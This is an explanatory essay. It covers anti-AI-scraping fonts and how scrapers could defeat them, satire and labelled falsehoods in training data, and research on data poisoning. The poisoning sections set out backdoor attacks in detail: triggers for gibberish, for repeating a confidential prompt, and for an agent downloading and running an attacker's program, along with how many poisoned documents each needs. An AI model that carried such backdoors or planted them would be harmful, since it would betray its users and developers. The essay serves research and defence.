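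Reports disagree about when the font came out. Fstoppers gives October 2025, but Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* reported at the end of July 2026 that the font had "just dropped" and was at version 18. The public release was therefore most likely in July 2026, and the project may have begun in October 2025.

According to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026), the font's makers sorted their dictionary into about 250 pools of grammatically similar words, so that a plural noun, for example, is swapped for another plural noun. The encoder swaps about a quarter of the words in a passage. Fstoppers says it swaps a quarter of the content words, which would be fewer. The makers want the altered text to stay fluent because AI companies' quality filters throw out text that looks like nonsense.

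The decoy text is less fluent than this suggests. ShieldFont's *Live demo* is a fictional blog post with one protected paragraph. In the page's code, that paragraph mentions a walk "that dubbed into a overview" and promises to explain "why I beefed microwaving that". Apart from the encoder's failure to change "a" to "an", the grammar is mostly right, but the text doesn't read like normal English.

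The makers' own tests suggest that filters usually reject the treated text too. When they tried FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores pages by educational value, about one in ten passages that had passed before the treatment still passed afterwards. They also found that 55.8 per cent of treated passages no longer made their original factual claim.

Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 56 of the 1,000 passages would enter a training set without their original claim. But the 55.8 per cent applies to all treated passages, not just those that passed the filter, so the estimate holds only if passages that lost their claim pass as often as those that kept it. They probably pass less often, because a swap that destroys a claim will often also make the sentence odd.

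Suppose passages that kept their claim are twice as likely to pass as the others. If the others pass at rate *r*, then 558*r* + 442 × 2*r* = 100, so *r* is about 0.07 and about 39 passages without their claim pass. The published figures are consistent with any number from 0 to 100, since all the passages that passed could be among the 442 that kept their claim.

The text a scraper receives can also lose the original claim without making a false one. "The museum is closed on Tuesdays" is false and believable, while "The knight rode his engine into battle" is just strange. The makers write on GitHub, where they publish the code, that "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it".

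### Discarded text and false text

For a novelist who wants to keep her work out of training data, the 900 discarded passages are successes. The other 100 are partial failures, because about three quarters of the words in them are still hers. For someone who wants to damage a model, the 900 are useless, and only the passages that enter the training data with a false and believable meaning could help.

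ShieldFont's makers mostly describe the first aim. They told Creative Bloq that they wanted "to turn the content itself into the opt-out" because scrapers ignore robots.txt, the file websites use to tell bots to stay away. Their test results support that aim much better than they support the headlines' talk of "poison".

Sans AI is a font that looks like Courier but turns into nonsense when scraped, according to Foley (2026) in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*. The scraped text isn't meant to be believable. The advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne, RMIT University and the Australian Writers' Guild launched the font at the beginning of December 2026, according to Bledsoe (2026) in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*. Gach (2026) made a stronger claim in the headline *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI*.

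Two days after Gach's article, MacWright (2026) published *Sans AI*, which examines the tool's output. He was sceptical from the start, partly because RMIT had promoted an earlier font, Sans Forgetica, as a way to help people remember what they read, and later research found that it didn't work.

MacWright found that the tool's option for social media alters the text itself instead of using a font. It stores each word backwards, so that "Okay" becomes "yakO", and adds an invisible character that makes the browser display the word from right to left. Unicode includes such characters for scripts like Arabic and Hebrew. The tool also replaces many letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and scatters other invisible characters between the letters.

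A website can store each letter under a code from Unicode's Private Use Area, a range of codes with no standard meaning, and add a font to the page that draws the right letter for each code. A scraper that copies only the text gets codes that most programs display as empty boxes.

The tool also adds a notice to AI systems that the author doesn't consent to their use of the text. The notice is hidden from visitors, but scrapers can read it because it is in ordinary characters. Its fixed wording makes protected pages easy to find, whether a company wants to respect the request or undo the disguise.

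MacWright didn't test whether Sans AI stops any scraper or model. He published the codes for one short text, which begins "Okay, so how does this thing work?", and every letter that occurs more than once in it has the same code each time. That makes it a simple substitution cipher, which a solver can break by looking for common letters and patterns. A company wouldn't need to solve it, because the font that serves as the key is embedded in the page's code, so anyone who archives the code has the key too.

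*AI Shield*, an older plugin for the publishing software WordPress, uses an even simpler method. It puts invisible spaces inside words and replaces the normal spaces between words with unusual ones. Its developers expect this to work only until AI companies start cleaning the text, and write that lasting protection requires "a social and/or legal solution". According to its listing, the plugin may no longer be maintained.

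Hidden text can also have a narrower aim than keeping a page out of training, which is to stop models from memorising the page well enough to repeat it. *ExpShield* (Liu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adds tokens that are invisible to visitors and hard for a model to predict, which draw the training away from the real text. One test measured how well an attacker could tell whether a model had trained on a given text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to slides by Liu, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.55, and the number of attempts needed to extract a text from the model rose from 100 to more than 100,000. These results apply only if the added tokens reach the model, because an extractor that removed them would leave the original text unprotected.

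### Cleaning up the characters

A program can easily undo AI Shield and the social media option of Sans AI by normalising characters, which means converting unusual ones to their standard equivalents. For AI Shield, the program has to delete the invisible characters and replace the odd spaces with normal ones. Deleting every invisible character would damage Persian text, but the program can be set to delete only those between Latin letters. It can undo the reversed words by applying Unicode's published rules for displaying text, as every browser does.

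Look-alike letters take slightly more care. A program can safely flag a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. But in MacWright's sample, both letters of "so" are Cyrillic, so the program would also have to check the neighbouring words. All these steps are simple text operations that take almost no computing time per page, and they work without knowing which tool the author used.

None of this affects ShieldFont, because its decoys are ordinary English words in ordinary letters. None of it recovers text from the Private Use Area either, because those codes have no standard equivalents.

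### Reading the font

With these tools, a company can use the font itself to recover the text that readers see. The museum can't keep its font secret, because every visitor's browser must download it to display the page. ShieldFont's makers tried this attack on their own font file and recovered all the word pairs without error.

The standard version of ShieldFont alternates between three substitution tables, called alpha, beta and gamma. A company that extracted all three could restore any page that used them. It might also restore old copies that contain only extracted text, by trying each table and keeping the result to which a language model assigned the highest probability. For example, "rode his horse" is much more probable than "rode his engine". ShieldFont's makers also offer a tool for creating private tables. To restore pages that use those, a company would need the font file from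 each site.

But the company first has to realise that a page has a misleading font. In *Noroboto* (2026), a team at Tritium, which makes software for legal documents, examined this problem in contracts. They created documents with embedded fonts whose displayed letters didn't match the underlying character codes, then asked AI systems about them.

When the whole document was in private codes, the systems detected it. ChatGPT 5.5 treated a version with one code per letter as a cipher and solved it. The team then gave each letter four codes and varied the drawings slightly. The leading models, working as agents with reasoning turned on, still recovered the text by rendering the document as an image and running text recognition on it. Some free chatbots invented the contents, including one that named Google as a party to the agreement.

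The team then made a contract in which people saw "Maryland" and the stored characters spelled "Delaware". When given the Word file, every system they tested reported that Delaware law governed the contract, and most made the same mistake with a PDF. The systems had read the stored text correctly and had no indication that it differed from the visible text. Tritium sells software that checks for such fonts, and its team doesn't report how many systems it tested or how often, so this is weak evidence of how common the failure is. But it suggests that believable decoys are much harder to detect than gibberish. Filters are also less likely to discard them, which helps someone trying to mislead a model.

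Tritium proposes checking a font by drawing every letter and digit in it, running text recognition on the images, and comparing the results with the characters that the codes should represent. The team's test program passed one of Google's normal fonts and rejected a font with "M" and "D" swapped. A company would need to check each font only once, and many websites share the same fonts.

The check would probably miss ShieldFont, because the check draws characters one at a time and so never triggers rules that replace whole words. A company could look for those rules directly. Rules that join "f" and "i" are normal, but rules that turn whole words into other words would stand out. Looking for them would take little computing power, but somebody has to think of adding this step to the software that collects the pages.

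### Turning the page into a picture

The most general remedy is to render each page as a browser would and read the text from the image. This defeats ShieldFont, Sans AI and AI Shield even if the scraper doesn't know how they work. Posch (2026) notes in *ShieldFont* that it makes scraping significantly more expensive. ShieldFont's makers accept that it would work, and they say on GitHub that they aim to make scraping too expensive to be worthwhile.

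But text recognition has become cheap, and AI developers already use it to produce training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, reported that its olmOCR software could convert a million PDF pages for less than $200. It used the software to add scientific papers to the training data of its Olmo 3 models. In October 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its recognition model could produce training data from more than 200,000 pages a day on one chip.

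Reading the two billion pages of a monthly Common Crawl archive would cost about $400,000 at $200 per million pages, and would take 100 chips about 100 days at DeepSeek's speed. Both estimates are too low, because a long web page is as long as several PDF pages, and an AI company would first have to download the fonts and render the pages. A leading company could still afford it at ten times the cost.

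Reading every page as a picture would still be a poor use of money, because almost every picture would contain the same words as the page's code, and text recognition makes mistakes. Developers use it on scanned PDFs because those have no stored text to copy. For web pages, it would make more sense to check the fonts first and read only the suspicious pages as pictures. If one page in 10,000 had a suspicious font, the company would have to read only 200,000 pages this way, which would cost $40 at $200 per million. At that price, these fonts will probably keep working only while too few websites use them for companies to bother checking.

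### The cost to readers

A screen reader would read ShieldFont's decoys aloud, so ShieldFont hides the protected text from screen readers and offers a button that reveals the real words. The button requires JavaScript, and the browser must first complete a long chain of calculations, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer and about 14 on a slow device. According to Fstoppers, this feature is still in beta and doesn't fully meet web accessibility standards.

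The delay is there because a scraper could press the same button. But at an assumed price of four cents for an hour of processor time, 2.5 seconds costs less than three thousandths of a cent, or about $28 for a million passages. The makers explain in the demo that a longer puzzle would achieve nothing, because scrapers would switch to text recognition and only the readers who need the button would have to wait.

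Sans AI gives blind visitors meaningless codes with no explanation. In the code that MacWright published, a label makes screen readers skip the notice to AI systems but not the scrambled text.

Sighted people can get the wrong text too. One reader who commented on Posch's article needs high magnification and fixed fonts, and complained of seeing the decoys. The same reader had trouble with dark-mode extensions and a phone's simplified reading view, and noted that people who use special fonts for dyslexia would also be affected. ShieldFont can display a warning when its font fails to load. Without one, these readers can't tell why a sentence contains odd words, and they won't suspect a mistake if the decoy is believable, as "Tuesdays" would be.

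Search engines, translation tools and the copy command also use the stored characters. A search engine would list the museum's page under "Tuesdays", and a tourist who translated the page would get the wrong day. When someone copies protected text, ShieldFont can put a notice on the clipboard so that they don't unknowingly paste decoys. Reece (2026) called the font very clever but objected that "we shouldn't make the web worse to combat AI". Posch suggested using it only for archived material or for pages the owner doesn't want search engines to list.

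Protecting current information this way is particularly risky. If a visitor asks a chatbot when the museum is open and the chatbot retrieves the page's code, it will give her the decoy hours. The museum would then have misled its own visitor, even if no model ever trained on the page.

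## Jokes, satire and labelled falsehoods as training text

Jokes, satirical news stories and statements openly labelled false can mislead a model in ordinary text, without special fonts or odd characters. One example is a columnist's joke about the opening hours of a museum that no longer exists. People can tell from the tone, the setting or the label that such text isn't meant to be believed. A model may fail to recognise this, or may recognise it and still learn the false claim in training.

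### Whether models get the joke

Early chatbots often missed satire. In 2023, participants at a summer school gave ChatGPT 100 headlines, half of them from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. According to the school's report, *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), ChatGPT recognised 28 of the 50 satirical headlines but took others, such as "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky", for real news. It also mistook seven of the serious headlines for satire.

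The strongest models of 2026 explain whole satirical articles very well. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested models on articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate, whose jokes often depend on local politics and slang. The models had to name the real person, event or habit that each article mocked and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers out of five. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 4.5 for identifying the target and 5 for the explanation. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 2 for identifying the target and often repeated an article's invented people and events as fact.

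Gemini had no reference answers, so it couldn't fully check claims about local events. Three of the researchers also marked 50 answers from one small model. Their marks broadly rose and fell with Gemini's, but the researchers often disagreed with one another about the explanations. The models were asked to explain satire, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

Satire is much harder to notice when a sentence stands alone. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) took single sentences from satirical and serious Romanian news, replaced names with tags, and translated parts of the sentences into other languages. Experts checked 391 of the resulting sentences. On these, GPT-5 and several GPT-6 models scored between 55 and 61 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to satirical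 and serious sentences. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would give roughly 50. Fine-tuning raised the score of Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, from 62 to 73, so the sentences contained clues that the model had missed before fine-tuning.

But removing the names also removes much of what a reader would use to tell satire from news. Whether a sentence about a minister opening a bridge to nowhere is satire may depend on which minister it names. Smădu and colleagues compared the models' answers with agreed labels, not with individual readers' answers, so a person might do badly on the same sentences. Transcripts of speech have a similar problem because they leave out tone of voice, which often signals sarcasm. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 67 for GPT-4o on labelled dialogue.

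*Cards Against LLMs* (2026) compared five leading models' choices with people's over 9,894 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players pick the funniest card to complete a phrase. The models agreed only modestly with people and much more with one another. This measures taste more than understanding, since a model can understand a joke and still prefer another one. The models also preferred cards in certain positions, which explains part of the difference.

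Humour that belongs to one community is harder to test. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian public debate, a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can signal sarcasm. Common sarcasm tests don't include this signal, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can detect sarcasm in Nigerian posts. Many English speakers elsewhere would miss the signal too.

### Glue on pizza

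The best-known case of a chatbot presenting a joke as serious advice involved Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. In May 2024, one answer recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. The advice matched a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. Another answer recommended eating a small rock every day, an idea from an Onion article that a geology software company had copied onto its website.

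The glue advice came from the pages that Google's search engine retrieves for each AI Overviews query, though it is sometimes cited as a case of bad training data. Within about a week, Google limited satire and forum posts in these answers, which didn't require training a new model. The rock advice also shows how easily a joke can lose its label. Visitors to the software company's website had less to warn them than readers of The Onion, who know what kind of newspaper it is.

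Even a model that identifies a source as unreliable may still use it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a common error was for a model to label a source, such as a fan fiction site, unreliable early in its reasoning, then gradually stop taking this into account. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested answer. Their answers shifted towards the suggestion even when the prompt described its source as right 0 per cent of the time.

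*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. A bigger or newer model might therefore reject the joke about glue because it contradicts what the model has learned, yet accept a joke about the museum's opening hours, which it has no information to check.

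Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models favoured statements attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference.

### Why a label may not contain a false claim

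If a page says, "The following is false: the museum is closed on Mondays," pretraining rewards the model for predicting each word of the claim, including "Mondays", just as it would without the label.

A toy calculation shows why the model may learn to expect "Mondays" even without such a label. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to "Mondays" after "the museum is closed on", and suppose that the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal *a* + *bD*, where *D* is 1 if the label comes before the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, *b* is zero and *a* is −1.79, which makes Monday as likely as any other day (*p* = 1/7).

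Each training step on the labelled sentence raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the prediction. By the time the probability of "Mondays" after the label reaches 0.9, the log-odds have risen by about 4, half of it through *a*. Without the label, the log-odds are now about 0.2, so the model gives "Mondays" a probability of 0.55, even though it only ever saw the claim denied.

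If the training data also include ordinary sentences with the right day, they lower *a* again, and *b* comes to account for the difference. A real network has billions of weights and won't divide the change so neatly. But it uses many of the same weights for labelled and unlabelled text, so some of what it learns from one is likely to carry over to the other.

### Training on documents marked as false

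Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Believe It or Not*. They invented 24 false facts and had a language model write 40,000 documents for each, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each fact's documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then checked whether each copy believed its fact, meaning it answered questions and did tasks as if the fact were true.

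The facts ranged from plausible news to what the researchers called egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Without labels, training usually implanted the plausible facts, typically once the training set had between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The egregious facts needed more documents.

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. It began, "This is a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data", and said the purpose was to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. A longer warning that identified the false parts did no better on the plausible facts, and neither did a note saying that the document came from "Makebelievistan".

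When the researchers asked the model whether it could trust these documents, it easily spotted the warnings and recognised that the contents were false. So a model can read a label correctly and still learn the false claim below it as true. The experiment was an extreme case, however, because each document contained only a short warning alongside hundreds of words supporting the false claim. An article debunking a rumour usually devotes more of its length to the truth.

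Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work. They trained the model on conversations with an instruction that gave the false facts, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the facts. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. The same instruction only partly prevented belief when it was placed at the top of documents.

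*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a related explanation for unwanted habits. If the training prompt already asks for a habit, the model has less to learn from the examples and may later show the habit only when it gets a similar prompt. This doesn't easily explain why the longer warning failed, because that warning summarised the false story and so should also have made the document less surprising.

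Satire is pretence too, because its writer imitates a serious reporter. A model might store an Onion story as a performance rather than as news. But an ordinary Onion article contains no instruction to pretend, and Slocum and colleagues' results with documents suggest that even an explicit instruction would give only partial protection against storing the story as news.

Training can confine false claims to a particular context if it also shows the model what to do without that context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about thousands of false facts. A tag before each document stated its fact. They wanted a model that would believe whatever they put in the tag, so they also included ordinary questions without a fact, along with the original model's answers.

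On simple questions about new facts, the model treated the tagged fact as its own knowledge 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before training. Yet it kept most of its ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, an ability that ordinary training on a single false fact damaged. In the toy calculation, the ordinary answers left *a* unchanged.

### How deep the false belief goes

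A false fact learned this way can be hard to remove. When Slocum and colleagues told their models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense, belief in the false facts fell only slightly. When another model argued against them over four rounds of conversation, the trained models mostly kept affirming the plausible ones. Longer reasoning didn't help much. One model, trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, brought up the usual 350 °F in its reasoning but rejected it.

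The egregious facts were less stable. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers flagged most of the implanted facts as false but missed the most plausible ones.

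Correcting the fact may not correct everything the model learned from it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then on truthful ones. The models gave the right fact again, but still made decisions that followed from the false one. Another experiment used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some of the trained models dropped the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording had this effect even when the posts gave the uninflated count of 24.

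These documents had no labels, but the results matter for any test of what a model has learned from jokes. A company that asks its model whether people put glue on pizza may get the right answer and not notice that the joke still affects a shopping list the model writes.

### Learning to discount a source

A model may also learn during training which sources deserve less attention. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people random aliases. Some training sentences began with one of two meaningless tags and stated who an alias stood for. Sentences with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while sentences with the other never did.

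In a second round of training, the researchers introduced new aliases with the same tags but no questions or answers. The model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, absorbed more from sentences with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the tags. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which suggests that it may be larger in current models.

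However, in the first round the model also learned a little from the unreliable sentences, even though this made its predictions worse. The researchers think that seeing an alias next to a name was enough for the model to link them. Discounting a source therefore weakens a false claim but may not block it.

Slocum and colleagues found no such discounting when they changed the people and institutions named in their documents. Documents citing well-known experts, believable invented ones or no experts produced about the same level of belief. The two results are compatible, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted which answers would be right, while nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training set penalized the model for relying on a particular expert. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result as an inference about reliability from evidence spread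 over many training documents.

The web contains some evidence of this kind about The Onion, because other pages contradict many of its stories or describe it as satire. It contains almost no such evidence about a forum user who makes one joke.

A single joke also competes with accurate text in the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments with small models trained on contradictory answers. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59 per cent of the time, while most smaller ones did no better than chance. The study's explanation is that unpredictable errors are harder for a model to learn than answers that follow a rule, so a false system with consistent rules would be easier to learn than random errors. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that consistency among the documents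 mattered much more than realism. Jokes on a subject usually contradict one another, so they are less dangerous than a set of pages that all repeat one false story.

### Removing or labelling satire before training

A company can use a model that recognises satire to keep satire out of the next model's training data. It can exclude The Onion's own website by address alone, but copies and forum jokes require judgement. Because satire is rare, even a fairly low rate of false alarms can remove more serious text than satire. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged as satire about 28 per cent of the serious sentences in Smădu and colleagues' test. If one sentence in a hundred were satirical, a filter with that error rate would discard about 2,800 serious sentences in every 10,000 to catch at most 100 satirical ones. The error rate would probably be lower on whole pages, which give a filter much more context.

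The alternative is to keep the satire and mark where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text, which can help a model tell a meme about someone from a biography. Scrambled addresses worked too, so the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source rather than from recognising familiar names. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), adding addresses or detailed quality scores let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained without them on 100 billion. Coarse labels had no noticeable effect. These results are about how fast models learn, and don't show that the models absorbed fewer false claims.

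*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes including false claims in fine-tuning, as 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens, each marked as false and paired with a correction. Similar labelling failed for Slocum and colleagues, but here the correction also gives the model a true sentence to predict. In the toy calculation, training on "The museum is closed on Tuesdays" would bring *a* back down, which the word "false" can't do by itself.

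### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Slocum and colleagues gave each false fact far more weight in training than a joke on the web gets. Their 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens and made up half of the fine-tuning set. Meta reported pretraining the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, of which 20 million would be about one in 750,000. The false documents also came at the end of the model's training, so no later training could correct the error.

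Labels may also work differently in pretraining. Llama could already interpret the warnings when its fine-tuning began, while a new model is trained on many labelled falsehoods before it can interpret a label. But the new model has far more text from which to learn how reliable different sources are, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found their effect in models trained from scratch too.

False text's share of all training text may matter less than its share of the text on the same subject. Millions of pizza recipes contain no glue, so one old forum joke about adding it is unlikely to change what a model learns about pizza. If only five pages on the web mention the museum's opening hours, and one of them is the columnist's joke, that joke is much more likely to affect what the model learns.

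## Experiments that poison training data

Fine-tuning experiments can't show how much poisoned text is needed to change a model during pretraining, so several research groups have pretrained models from scratch with poisoned text in the data. The amount needed depends on whether the poisoner wants the model to react to a rare trigger, state one false claim as fact, or become worse at everything.

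### A trigger for gibberish

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest such experiment up to that time (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

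The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

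They then gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what the models wrote. Perplexity converts the average penalty −log *p* into a number of choices, so a perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 options. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already noticeably worse. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size.

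The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the training data shrinks as the total number of tokens grows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

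An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well against the smallest and largest models. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the training data, a poisoner would have needed about 5,400 documents against the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The other made Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. With Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

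The study didn't try to plant a false belief or make a model generally worse, and its largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 36 million. The attack showed no sign of weakening as the poisoned share fell in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that it would still work at one in 36 million. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get pages of random tokens past filters meant to remove such text.

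### What the poison competes with

A calculation shows why clean text did so little to protect these models. Suppose a phrase appears in the training data *f* times with a false ending and *t* times with a true one. If the model assigns probability *p* to the false ending, its total penalty on these passages is −*f* log *p* − *t* log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *f*/(*f* + *t*).

Only the poisoner writes the trigger, so *t* is zero and *p* is 1, no matter how many billions of other pages there are. None of those pages contradict the poisoned documents. The model still needs enough examples to learn to react to the trigger, which is presumably why 100 documents failed.

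A false fact usually does have to compete with accurate pages. If 250 poisoned pages give the museum's closing day as Monday and five accurate pages give Tuesday, *p* is 0.98. With 100,000 accurate pages, *p* is about 0.0025. Sources and how well claims fit together also have some effect on real models, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it implies that the number of pages needed to plant a false fact grows with the number of accurate pages on the same subject.

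*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found some evidence for this in medicine. It compared the unsupported medical claims that models made with the documents in their pretraining data. For OLMo and Alpaca, two open models, the claims tracked the proportion of supporting documents more closely than the number of them. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't plant the documents. The wording of the question also mattered. Every model denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain microchips.

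Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing just 0.001 per cent of models' training tokens with medical falsehoods made the models more likely to make harmful medical errors. The models' scores on standard medical tests didn't fall, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. But the falsehoods made up a much larger share of the training text on their own subjects than of the text as a whole.

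In another experiment, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They wrote questions and answers about 50 factual comparisons, such as whether California is larger than Texas, and 50 comparisons between products. The factual answers were always wrong, and the product answers always favoured a randomly chosen product. The finished models tended to favour the planted answers on questions they hadn't seen in training, without needing a trigger.

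The poison amounted to 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison if the researchers divided it evenly. A million tokens is more than twice as much text as all 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents combined. The researchers didn't try smaller amounts for false beliefs, so a million tokens may be far more than necessary. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that 250 documents could change what a model believes about a well-known fact.

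### Making a model worse in general

Someone who wants to make a model worse overall has to compete with the whole training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results.

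Cutting the poison's share of the training text to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth if *a* is 1, and to a tenth if *a* is 0.5. Because the damage depends on the share in both cases, doing the same damage to a model trained on ten times as much text takes ten times as much poison, as long as *C* and *a* stay the same.

Both *C* and *a* changed somewhat during training, and at one fixed point in training both were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage, while a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the share of poison falls, so the net effect of model size depends on that share.

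Halder and colleagues expected *a* to be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the model's weights by a distance proportional to ε, and a well-trained model's weights are near a minimum of the penalty on clean text, where the penalty rises with the square of the distance. Halving the poison should therefore quarter the damage. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers. Their explanation is that much of the useful information in training data comes from rare, extreme examples. A learner that limits the influence of such examples also limits the influence of poison, but it loses some of that information. In an exactly solvable simplified model, balancing the two gives an exponent below 2, so small amounts of poison do more harm than the researchers' original reasoning predicts. They present the link between this simplified model and real language models as a hypothesis.

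Even so, the amounts are large. 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents as long as those in the gibberish experiment. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall damage.

A successful backdoor doesn't cause this damage as a side effect. When the prompt didn't contain the trigger, Zhang and colleagues couldn't distinguish the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish from clean ones by the perplexity of their answers. If a protester planted such a trigger, the model would still work normally for everyone who didn't type it.

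### Whether the change survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, to make it helpful and safe. This later stage, called post-training, uses data that companies select more carefully, and it might remove what the model learned from the poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Besides false beliefs, they planted three triggers meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the false beliefs, the gibberish and the repeated prompts were all still measurable after post-training. Some models produced gibberish every time the trigger appeared. The trigger for harmful requests did not make the poisoned models less safe than clean ones, although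 it often made their answers incoherent.

The gibberish trigger also worked after post-training when only 0.001 per cent of the data (about a million tokens) was poisoned. The effect was less clear at a tenth of that. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The threshold for this behaviour was therefore in roughly the same range in both studies, although they used different documents and measured the result at different stages.

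More complicated behaviour seems to need much more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three stages of clean post-training.

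When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned and the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Post-training barely weakened either backdoor. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and their average score on general tests after pretraining was within one point of a clean model's.

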